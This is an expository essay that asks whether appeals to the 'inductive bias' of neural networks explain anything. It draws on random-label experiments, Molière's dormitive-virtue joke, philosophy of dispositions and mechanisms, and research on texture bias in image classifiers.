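# Whether inductive bias explains what a neural network learned or only names the question

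## What training data leave open, and what "inductive bias" is said to settle

In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes examples of inputs with their correct outputs and returns a function. The function is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, for example a label to every photograph or a next word to every stretch of text. The examples almost never cover all the inputs and don't determine the outputs for the rest, so different functions can fit them equally well. The learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it return one of these functions rather than another.

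The problem is acute for neural networks because they are large enough to fit almost any set of examples in many ways. Some of these fits predict new cases well and others badly, yet training tends to find a good one. Researchers often attribute this to the network's inductive bias. Whether that explains anything depends on what else they say about the bias. On its own, it may amount to little more than saying that something made training produce the function it did.

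### Eight functions for five examples

A small example shows how much the training data leave open. Suppose a learner has to find a yes/no function of three binary inputs, a, b and c. There are 2^3 = 8 possible inputs. Since a function can answer yes or no on each, there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. Training supplies the answers for five of the eight inputs: no for 000, 001 and 010, and yes for 110 and 111. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining functions, which leaves 8. These eight functions agree on the five labeled inputs, and together they give every possible combination of answers on the other three, 011, 100 and 101.

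On each of those three inputs, four of the eight functions output yes and four output no, so a majority vote among the functions that fit always ties. A sixth example would leave four functions, which would again split evenly on each of the two inputs still unlabeled.

Three of the eight have short descriptions:

| Unlabeled input | "a is 1" | "a and b are both 1" | "at least two of the three are 1" |
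|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | no | no | yes |
| 100 | yes | no | no |
| 101 | yes | no | yes |

All three rules fit the five examples exactly. A person may well feel that one rule is the natural one, but that feeling does not come from the examples.

With realistic inputs, the training data cover an even smaller share of the possibilities. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel. The number of possible images of that size has about 7,400 digits, and the training set contains 50,000 images.

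### Restriction and preference

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes him as defining a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." Bias therefore includes everything that influenced the choice of function except the fit to the examples. The definition is so general that attributing a result to inductive bias does not by itself identify the bias.

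A bias can take the form of a restriction, in which case there are functions that the learner cannot return at all. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, had this kind in view when they warned that a learner with a fixed language for its concepts may be unable to describe the right one, and so unable to learn it. Or it can take the form of a preference: the learner could return any of the functions, but favors some over others. (Gordon and desJardins speak of representational and procedural bias, which is nearly the same division.)

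Either form breaks the tie in the three-input case. A learner that can express only functions of a single input must return "a is 1", since no other such function fits the five examples. A learner that can express all 256 functions but prefers the one with the fewest yes answers returns "a and b are both 1". If it prefers the one with the most yes answers, it labels all three unlabeled inputs yes.

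The difference between a restriction and a preference matters in practice for neural networks. If the label for 001 had been yes, the single-input learner could not have fitted the examples, whereas the learner with only a preference can fit any labels. So one way to look for a restriction is to give a learner labels with no pattern and see whether it fails to fit them.

### Where a bias could sit in a network

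A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear step in between. The numbers by which it multiplies are its weights, and there are often millions or billions of them. Each setting of the weights yields one function, and training searches for a good setting. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this process is fully observable, since researchers can record every weight at every moment. The difficulty is that the ingredients interact, and each may be a source of bias.

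The architecture is the fixed plan that determines which numbers combine with which. It limits the functions that the network can produce with any setting of the weights, and it makes some of those functions easier to learn than others. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, cite this as the classic case of a bias that engineers built in deliberately, toward classifications that stay the same when an object moves across the image.

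Initialization is the choice of starting values for the weights, usually random numbers of a typical size. The scale at which a network starts can make a large difference. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a small network of 200 hidden units learns to imitate another network. When they scale the small network's output by 0.1, its weights move far during training and gather around the directions that the imitated network uses. When they scale the output by 30, the weights hardly move, although the training error still falls.

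The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights. Gradient descent works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the training error, then moves all the weights a little in those directions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but computes each step from a random part of the data. The size of the steps and the amount of data per step affect both the speed of training and the weights it reaches. In the experiments that Simon and colleagues review, larger steps and smaller portions of data steer training toward regions where the error changes less sharply as the weights vary.

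Training data belong in this list, even though a bias is supposed to be what the data do not settle, because what a network comes to favor depends partly on the inputs it has seen. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on images with random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second. The paper attributes this to an alignment between the weights and the main directions of variation in the images, which arises even when the labels carry no information.

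### Fitting labels that mean nothing

The simplest explanation of why neural networks predict well would be that, despite their size, they can learn only a limited set of fairly regular functions, so any of these that fits the training examples will also do well on new cases. Classical theorems in statistical learning theory show that if the class of functions available to a learner is small enough for the number of examples, its error on those examples is probably close to its error on new data.

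Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by replacing the label of every one of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that two pictures of frogs might be labeled "truck" and "airplane". They then trained several ordinary networks on these labels, with the same optimizer settings as before. Two were small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and Alexnet, and two were plain networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 per training image.

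The table gives the accuracies, in percent, of networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Every network reached a training accuracy of 100 on the true labels. Random guessing would score 10 on the test images.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
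| Alexnet (small) | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks learned the random labels almost without error, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also fitted the labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with noise. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels. When trained on the true labels, the same network classified 59.80 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

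The explanation therefore cannot be a limit on what the networks can express, at least not the kind of limit the classical theorems require. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) considers whether the limit could instead be on the functions the optimizer actually reaches, and concludes that the experiment rules this out too. If the optimizer reached only a small class of functions, the random labels would have led to many training errors, and they did not.

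In further runs, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. The networks fitted these mixed sets perfectly as well, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. In such a run, the network learns a function that fits every training image that kept its true label, yet predicts poorly. When trained on those images alone, the same network learns a different function that also fits them all and predicts well.

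Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their proof projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and places a threshold just below each one. Each threshold has one hidden unit, which responds only to numbers above it. The lowest input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one at a time to match each label exactly. The CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, have 2,352 numbers each, so the formula gives 102,352 weights. Every network in the table had more than ten times as many, though arranged differently.

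The penalties and tricks that engineers add on purpose do not account for the result either. When Zhang and colleagues added random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small Inception network's test accuracy rose from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. This is a real gain, but the network had reached most of that accuracy without them. The optimizer's success in fitting the training data does not explain the result, since it fits random labels too. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that proving the optimizer converges may reveal nothing about generalization, meaning correct prediction on new examples.

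The architecture still matters. All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from about 50 to about 86 percent. The convolutional networks evidently favor functions that generalize better than those the plain networks favor, but they can also represent functions that generalize badly, so what needs explaining looks like a preference, in Mitchell's terms.

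### The bare appeal

Since no one wrote this preference into the training objective, researchers call it an implicit inductive bias. At this stage the phrase only labels a gap in the explanation. An appeal to inductive bias is bare when someone credits the bias with selecting the learned function without specifying what the bias favors or what in the system produces it. Under Mitchell's definition, such a claim could hardly be false, because the examples did not single out the learned function and "inductive bias" is the term for whatever else did. Molière's doctor gives the same kind of answer when he says that opium brings sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

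It is easy to find papers that appeal to inductive bias without specifying it, and they occasionally admit this. Dorrell and colleagues write that a learner's inductive bias chooses among explanations that fit similarly well, and that beyond this "the inductive bias is not rigorously defined". They then adopt a working definition based on its effect, in which a learner is biased toward the functions that it generalizes with low error. This definition is quite useful for measurement. Their method trains a second network to generate labelings that the first can learn from about 30 examples, and for linear regression it finds, as expected, labels that a straight line can separate. But under this definition, a network's bias toward a function cannot explain its low error on that function, because the two phrases mean the same thing.

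The April 2026 survey by Simon and colleagues shows that researchers still appeal to inductive bias, and that the more careful ones find the explanation incomplete. They report the modern statistical answer to how a good function emerges from such an enormous class, which is that deep learning has an implicit inductive bias "towards simple, well-generalizing functions". Explaining good generalization by a bias toward functions that generalize well only repeats the question. "Simple" could be informative, but only once someone fixes a measure of simplicity and shows that training favors functions that are simple by that measure.

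Simon and colleagues believe that the answer captures an important principle and that the task now is to specify how the bias arises in actual networks. They expect this to require close study of the training process and to depend on particular properties of deep learning and natural data. They list as an open problem whether networks minimize some precise measure of complexity and, if so, which one, such as the length of the shortest program for the function, the size of a circuit or the size of the weights. Researchers have characterized the tendency precisely only in highly specific settings. Ten years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had similarly concluded that no one had yet found a formal measure by which these enormous networks count as simple.

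### Why this function, and why a good one

The difficulty is partly that "explain" can refer to two questions: why training returned this function rather than another that fits the training data equally well, and why this function predicts new cases correctly. A complete answer to the first question can leave the second unanswered.

An example from Gordon and desJardins illustrates this, although they use it for a different purpose. A learner sees that a small blue cube is stable on a table and that a small red sphere is not. If it prefers to describe things by size and color, it concludes that small blue blocks are stable; if it uses only shape, it concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit. A small blue sphere then rolls off the table, so the shape learner was right. Its preference for shape is enough to explain why it settled on cubes, but explaining why it predicted correctly also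 requires mentioning how spheres behave on tables. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this point by showing that no learner does better than any other when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

For one simple kind of learner Zhang and colleagues answer the first question in full. A linear model multiplies each of the d numbers in an input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are at least as many weights as examples, then in general some setting of the weights fits the labels exactly, and if there are more weights than examples, infinitely many do. Now let SGD start with all weights at zero. Every step adds some multiple of a training input to the weights, so the final list of weights w is a sum of such multiples:

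w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

When none of the training inputs is a combination of the others, exactly one setting of this form fits all the labels. It also has the smallest norm (the length of the vector w) of any exact fit, because every other exact fit adds to it a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes w longer.

This explanation does more than name a bias, because it specifies what the bias favors (a small norm) and what produces it (SGD started at zero). It also implies that, with a different start, any part of the starting weights orthogonal to the training inputs would survive training unchanged and make the norm larger.

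A small norm does not by itself explain good prediction. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a version of the method that needs only the similarities between pairs of images. It misclassified 1.2 percent of the test images, which is very good for a model that fits its training labels exactly and has no penalty. Its norm was about 220. When they passed the images through a standard filter before fitting, the test error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose to 390. Norms computed on differently prepared images may not be comparable, but then the norm alone cannot explain the better prediction either. Zhang and colleagues judged the small norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

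## Opium's sleep-inducing power: what is wrong with the explanation and what is right with it

Argan, the hypochondriac in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, first performed on 10 February 1673, says that opium has a sleep-inducing power. At the end of the play, his brother brings in a company of actors to make him a doctor, and they examine him in a mixture of Latin and French. One of them asks why opium makes people sleep. Argan replies that it contains a *virtus dormitiva*, a sleep-inducing power, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus sings that this is a very good answer and that he deserves to enter their learned body.

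Argan needs no knowledge of opium to give this answer. In the 1682 text of *Le Malade imaginaire*, his brother promises him beforehand that he will get his lines in writing. In a longer version of the scene, a second examiner asks why rhubarb and senna, two common laxatives, purge the bile. Argan answers that they contain a purgative power, and the chorus is just as pleased. He likewise recommends the same treatment for dropsy, asthma and fever, which is an enema, then bleeding, then purging. When asked what to do if the illness persists, he recommends repeating all three.

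The philosopher Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, writes the explanation in a general form, where F is any thing and φ is anything that it reliably does:

F reliably φs because F has a φ-ing virtue.

"Virtue" is an old word for a power, and Taylor uses it interchangeably with "disposition", the usual term in philosophy today. A disposition is a property concerning what a thing would do in certain conditions. For example, a fragile vase would break if someone dropped it. An explanation based on inductive bias can easily take the same form as the opium explanation, as in "the network reliably generalizes because it has a generalizing bias".

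### Four objections

Most philosophers since Molière's time have agreed that the explanation fails, but they disagree about why. Taylor sorts their objections into four groups.

In 1665, eight years before the play, Joseph Glanvill criticized the claim that fire burns because of its heat as repetition, calling it "an empty dry return to the Question". Nothing can explain itself, so an explanation has to cite a different fact from the one it explains. If having a sleep-inducing power just means that people who take opium fall asleep, Argan has stated the same fact twice. John Locke similarly argued that someone who attributes digestion to a digestive faculty says only that something able to digest does the digesting.

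A defender can reply that the power is something in the opium that is responsible for the pattern, rather than the pattern itself. This reply avoids the circularity, but the defender must now explain what that something is, and the sleep is the only evidence for it. The twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman listed dispositions with angels and devils among the things he would not accept without explanation. In Molière's day, critics called such powers occult, meaning that nobody could observe them or discover their nature. Taylor thinks the charges of circularity and mystery belong together, because the obvious way to escape one leads to the other. Someone who appeals to inductive bias must likewise either repeat the question or say what the bias is.

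Other critics accept that the power exists but doubt that it causes sleep. The standard example is a glass vase that falls off a desk and breaks. One can say that it broke because it was fragile, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* observes that many people would think the vase's irregular atomic structure is a better explanation. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson (1982) call such a property the causal basis of the disposition. Together with the right conditions, here the fall, it is enough to bring about the effect, so the fragility itself plays no part in causing the break. On this view, "sleep-inducing power" is only a placeholder for whatever property of opium puts people to sleep.

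Michael Strevens also rejects Argan's explanation, but his reason is that it is too abstract and leaves out the causal detail that an explanation needs. On his view, Argan may have pointed to a real cause and described it in too little detail. If Prior, Pargetter and Jackson are right instead, someone who has found the basis of the power can drop the power from her explanation altogether.

The remaining objection is that the power is too specific. Some historians attribute to Newton the view that a few powers may be fundamental, but not one as narrow as the power to cause sleep. Taylor considers this objection the most peripheral, since it does not apply to every explanation of the same general form. It deserves more weight for inductive bias, because a researcher could credit a network with a new bias for each task on which it does well. Nicolas Malebranche made a similar complaint about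 philosophers who gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening. A power that covers only one effect gives no reason to expect any other, so observations of other effects cannot count against it.

### What the answer gets right

Argan's answer still has some use. If everyone at a dinner falls asleep, the cause could be the hour, the wine or the heat of the room. Someone who blames the opium sets these aside and knows which substance to test. Taylor makes the same point when she asks whether the answer is at least useful for directing attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings.

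A lecture from 1998, *La vertu dormitive de l'opium*, traces the circularity to the question. Anyone who asks why opium makes people sleep has already granted that it has the power to do so, so mentioning the power adds nothing. But if someone asks why it is dangerous to take opium before driving, "because it has a sleep-inducing power" is a good answer. Argan himself uses such a label in the first scene of the play, when he goes through his apothecary's bill and comes to a "soporiferous, and somniferous" syrup, which he remembers with approval because it made him sleep well. He knew from the label what the syrup was for, though the apothecary could not have learned from it how to make the syrup. Similarly, a bias that nobody can yet account for may still explain something else, such as why a network fails on a particular kind of image.

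Opium's sleep-inducing power can also help explain why one person fell asleep sooner than another. In Taylor's example, Laura fell asleep more quickly than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. Critics mostly do not object to this explanation, because it identifies a difference between the two women. If they were otherwise alike, the opium accounts for Laura falling asleep sooner. But Argan's examiner wanted to know why opium puts people to sleep at all, which this comparison does not explain.

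The American philosopher Charles Peirce defended even the step from "opium puts people to sleep" to "opium has a dormitive virtue". According to *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue* (Legg, 1999), he regarded this kind of abstraction as a crucial and largely unnoticed step in much working inference. It may be crucial because having a noun for the power lets people ask whether it survives boiling, or whether a single ingredient of opium has all of it.

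Some metaphysicians go further and accept explanations by powers. Dispositional essentialists hold that at least the fundamental properties of things are powers with no further basis, and that these powers explain the laws of nature. One of them, Alexander Bird, explains why there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium by uranium's disposition to explode in a chain reaction before a lump of it gets that heavy. There is no ten-ton sphere of gold either, but that is an accident. Taylor points out that Bird's explanation has the same form as Argan's. Philosophers who study grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, also accept explanations in which the two facts are very similar, such as that the paint is red because it is scarlet.

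If these explanations are acceptable, form alone does not make Argan's a bad one. But they do little to support the bare appeal to inductive bias, because a network's bias is not a fundamental property. It must come from the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer and the data, all of which researchers can inspect and change.

### Taylor's resolution

Under Taylor's own theory, an explanation must meet two main conditions. It must give information about something the explained fact depends on, as "the brakes failed" does for a car crash. The dependence must also suit the context in which someone asks. She counts causation as one kind of dependence, along with others that include grounding and mathematical and conceptual relations.

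Argan's answer meets the condition about dependence if opium has a power distinct from the pattern of its effects and the pattern depends on that power, but not if the power is just the pattern itself. Taylor holds that a theory of explanation should leave it to metaphysics to settle which of these is true.

The answer can still be a poor one in some contexts. People in a medical setting typically want to know a drug's mechanism, partly because they may want to interfere with it. So Argan's answer may fail in a medical examination but be acceptable in a metaphysics seminar. Taylor compares the answer to a joke in the television comedy *Police Squad*, in which a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from, and a forensic scientist begins with the cooling of the Earth billions of years ago.

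She therefore doesn't judge the explanation good or bad as such. For neural networks, the metaphysical question can mostly stay open, because the context is more like the examination hall than the seminar. People who ask why a network generalizes usually want to predict when it will stop generalizing, or to build one that generalizes better. Mentioning the bias would help with neither, even if the bias were a genuine power of the network.

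### From a power to a mechanism

The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, whom Taylor quotes, gives the kind of answer an examiner would expect today. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which are similar in structure to peptides the body makes. These alkaloids bind to opiate receptors in the brain, which causes sleep.

Chemists and pharmacologists reached this answer about three hundred years after Molière's play. Early in the nineteenth century, the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner extracted from opium a crystalline substance that makes people drowsy by itself. He named it after Morpheus, the god of dreams, so the name still refers to the effect, much as Argan's did. But a chemist could now weigh the substance and look for it in other plants without observing its effect on anyone. In 1973, Candace Pert and Solomon Snyder reported that opiates bind to specific sites in brain tissue.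 They detected the binding with a radioactive drug and ground-up tissue, so this measurement did not rely on observing sleep either.

Opium's power to cause sleep depends on the brain as well as the drug, because morphine works by binding to receptors there. Argan was therefore wrong to place the power in the opium alone. A network's bias may likewise depend on a match between the architecture and the data, in which case studying the architecture alone would reveal only part of it.

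In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organized so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. A mechanism sketch leaves gaps where the parts or steps are not yet known. "Something in opium acts on something in the body, and sleep follows" is a sketch with almost nothing filled in. Identifying morphine fills one gap, and identifying the receptor fills another. McKitrick's sentence still leaves out how a bound receptor changes the activity of nerve cells, and why the result is sleep. Craver later warned that words such as "activate" and "process" can hide gaps, since they sound like descriptions of an activity but give no details. "Inductive bias" can hide a gap in the same way. Offering a sketch is fine as long as one marks what is missing.

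Even an empty sketch leads people to look for parts, which a bare regularity does not. The 1998 lecture gives the example of Ali Baba, who could predict that the cave would open whenever he said "Open Sesame" but had no idea why. The fountain makers of Florence knew that a suction pump would not raise water above 10.33 meters, but the explanation came only with Torricelli and the theory of atmospheric pressure.

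A plausible part may not belong to the mechanism. Under James Woodward's test in *Making Things Happen* (2003), X is a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not coincide with another change that affects Y. Giving a patient opium while darkening the room would therefore be a poor test of opium. Naloxone, a drug that occupies the receptors without activating them, allows a much better test of their role. A patient who is drowsy from morphine wakes up after receiving naloxone, although the morphine is still in the body. If the receptors had nothing to do with the drowsiness, blocking them should make no difference.

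Taylor notes that an approach like Woodward's might accept that Laura fell asleep because she took opium, since the opium made the difference. But it is hard to see how anyone could apply this test of what made the difference to the sleep-inducing power itself. They would have to remove the power from the opium and check whether people who take it stay awake. If the power is known only by its effect, their staying awake is the only sign that it has been removed.

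### Four questions about an inductive bias

Each objection to Argan's answer leads to a question that one can put to any claim about a network's inductive bias.

Glanvill's charge of repetition raises the question of whether the bias can be measured without the behavior it explains. A separate measurement guarantees that the explanation involves two facts. It also helps when the effect doesn't appear. A fragile cup in thick packing survives a fall, and a poison does not kill someone who takes the antidote in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this masking, where the disposition is present but something prevents its effect. Someone who can recognize a power only by its effect cannot tell whether it is masked or missing. For a neural network, a useful measurement might take place before training, or on inputs other than those whose labels the network predicts well.

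To answer Goodman's worry about mystery, we have to say what carries the bias. For opium, the carrier is morphine together with the receptors it acts on. For a network, it might be a convolutional layer or an optimizer that starts with all weights at zero. The carrier need not be a single part, since an architecture's preference might appear only with certain optimizers or data.

The causal objection leads to a third question, whether changing the bias changes the behavior as predicted, because a part that someone has identified may still have no effect on the behavior. The prediction matters because almost any drastic change to a network will alter its behavior somehow, just as a large enough dose of almost anything will alter a patient's. The account of the bias should therefore imply, before the experiment, in which direction the behavior will change and preferably by how much. Interventions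 also help with Strevens's demand for detail. Even with a complete record of the weights during training, researchers would still have to change some of them and observe the results to learn which ones matter.

The objection that the power is too specific raises the last question, what new observation would refute the claim. Gravity applies to both falling stones and planets, so a physicist who infers it from one can test it on the other, whereas Argan's power applies only to sleep. Asking for a possible refutation also exposes claims that survive only by adding exceptions. Someone who claims that a fragile vase would shatter if dropped can defend the claim by adding "other things being equal". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this risks saying only that the vase would shatter unless it didn't. A researcher who claims that networks prefer simple functions unless something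 interferes runs the same risk, and can avoid it by specifying beforehand what would count as interference.

A bare appeal to inductive bias fails on all four questions. Suppose someone explains a network's 86 percent accuracy on test images by its good inductive bias. The accuracy is the only evidence that the bias is good. The explanation does not identify a carrier, so there is nothing to change in an experiment. No result could refute it, because the same person could have blamed a bad bias if the network had scored 50 percent.

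"This architecture generalizes here and that one does not" is already more informative than "networks have a good bias", although it does not mention bias. The convolutional and plain networks that Zhang and colleagues trained are an example. As with Laura and Sarah, the outcomes differed, here in test accuracy, and another difference, the architecture, might explain why. Both networks had the same images and labels, so the data alone cannot explain the gap. The claim could also turn out to be false on other photographs. To look for a carrier, a researcher could change one feature of the convolutional network at a time, for instance by letting it use different weights at each position. Until someone does this, the comparison does not show which feature matters, just as Laura's sleep does not show which of the many substances in opium caused it.

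## Texture bias in image classifiers: a name for a behavior that was then investigated

"Texture bias", one of the best-known biases attributed to neural networks, is the reported tendency of convolutional networks to recognize objects by their surfaces rather than their outlines. The case is useful here because researchers named a pattern in the networks' answers before investigating what caused it.

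### A cat with elephant skin

Most photographs of cats show both a cat's outline and its fur. A network could label them correctly by either cue, and it would be hard to tell from its accuracy which one it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. Their best-known image is a cat with the skin of an elephant, which people still see as a cat. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

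The full experiment used 16 categories, including cat, car, clock and bottle. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. For manufactured things, a texture was a picture of many of them together, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that a network's failure to respond to a cue could not be due to a source picture it had never recognized. They then made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 images in total. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

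An answer counts as a shape answer if it names the category of the outline and as a texture answer if it names the category of the surface. All other answers drop out:

shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, with instructions that favored neither cue, and scored 95.9 percent. Among the networks, which date from 2012 to 2015, AlexNet scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

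### Two meanings of "texture bias"

Suppose someone asks why ResNet-50 called the cat an elephant and is told that the network has a texture bias. If "texture bias" means a shape score below 50 percent, this amounts to saying that the network went by texture on this image because it usually does so on such images. That is as circular as Argan's answer about opium, though we do learn that the mistake was typical.

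The phrase can also refer to a cause, meaning something about convolutional networks or their training that leads them to rely on texture and therefore to score low. A bias in this sense could explain the score, but the score alone is no evidence of what the cause is, or that there is a single cause. People can easily confuse the two meanings by measuring the behavior and then citing the bias as its cause.

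The two meanings also apply to different things. The score describes the function that training returned, whereas inductive bias in Mitchell's sense is a property of the learner. The conflict images serve the same purpose as the three unlabeled inputs in the earlier example with a, b and c. A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture may agree on nearly all ordinary photographs, and the conflict images show which of them the network has learned, but not why it learned that one.

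The score is still useful for comparing networks. It shows, for instance, that VGG-16 classifies by texture more often than AlexNet does. It can also be used to predict answers to new images of the same kind. If ResNet-50 gives either a shape or a texture answer to such an image, there is about a 78 percent chance that it will be the texture answer. Predictions about other kinds of image are less reliable. When Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer, the networks' texture bias was weaker.

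### Changing the data, the objective and the architecture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training task caused the texture bias. Earlier work had shown that a network can classify ImageNet photographs quite well from small patches alone, so training on them may do little to make a network learn whole shapes. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the outlines mostly intact but made the textures useless for predicting the label. To confirm that the textures no longer helped, they trained a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0 percent of images on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0 percent on the repainted version.

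An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape score of 81 percent, up from 22. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The experiment shows that the architecture can learn to go by shape, so the bias is not a restriction. It is weaker evidence about the source of the preference, because once the textures are random, a rule based on texture no longer fits the training labels, and almost any learner that can use shape would switch to shape. The preference is also not peculiar to ImageNet. A larger network trained on Open Images, another photograph collection, had a similar preference for texture.

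Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether the architecture favors texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, once to classify the shape and once to classify the texture. One set contained large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter. If convolutional networks generally favored texture, the small letters should have been easier to learn.

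They then varied the training on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The usual procedure shows the network a random crop of each photograph, which can be as small as 8 percent of the image. Hermann and colleagues predicted that these crops would favor texture, because cropping often cuts off part of the object's outline but leaves its surface visible. They also expected more varied lighting and image quality to favor shape. The table gives shape scores in percent for ResNet-50. The starting values differ slightly because each comparison has its own baseline.

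| Change to training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted images in place of ImageNet (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22 | 81 |
| Center crops in place of random crops | 19.5 | 28.4 |
| Color distortion | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Color distortion, blur and noise | 19.5 | 36.1 |
| The same, with crops of at least 64 percent of the image | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| The same, on more of the images and with three times as much training | 19.5 | 62.2 |
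| Predicting how far an image has been rotated, in place of its label | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| Matching altered copies of the same image (SimCLR) | 21.9 | 37.0 |
| Attention in place of convolution | 23.2 | 20.2 |

Both predictions were right about the direction. The crops and distortions together moved the score by more than 40 points without any stylized images. The training objective seems to matter less than the table suggests, because SimCLR also applies its own crops, blur and color distortion. When Hermann and colleagues applied the same alterations while training with ordinary labels, the score was 40.4, higher than with SimCLR.

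Replacing convolution with attention, which combines information from nearby positions according to their content, hardly changed the score. This matters because the phrase "texture bias of convolutional networks" seems to imply that convolution causes the bias. The architecture as a whole still has some effect. With random crops of the same photographs, AlexNet scored 28.2 and VGG-16 scored 11.2.

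Hermann and colleagues also froze the trained networks' weights and trained a simple classifier to predict the shape category of a conflict image from the activity of a late layer. The classifier was right for 77.9 percent of the images with AlexNet and 66.2 percent with ResNet-50, whereas guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25 percent of the time. Much of the shape information was therefore present in the networks but had little influence on their answers, and some of it disappeared in the last layers. The term "texture bias" covers both a network that cannot detect shapes and one that detects them but classifies by texture.

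The network whose shape score reached 62.2 percent recognized 30.5 percent of a set of hand-drawn sketches, compared with 22.4 percent for the baseline, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent. The crops and distortions changed both the shape preference and the performance on sketches, and may have affected each separately, so the shape preference did not necessarily cause the better performance.

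### Does the test measure reliance on texture?

A network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict does not necessarily depend on texture when they agree, and may still classify images well when texture is removed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) use "preference" for following a cue in a conflict and "reliance" for depending on it. They argue that researchers had drawn conclusions about reliance from a test of preference.

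They also criticized the conflict images. The texture pictures contain color and small pieces of shape, such as the legs and backs of chairs. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers a larger area. Participants answered by clicking on icons of each category's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces; for local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and they removed color by converting the images to gray. Twenty people took the same test. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy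 on the unaltered photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (transformer, based on attention) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
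| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

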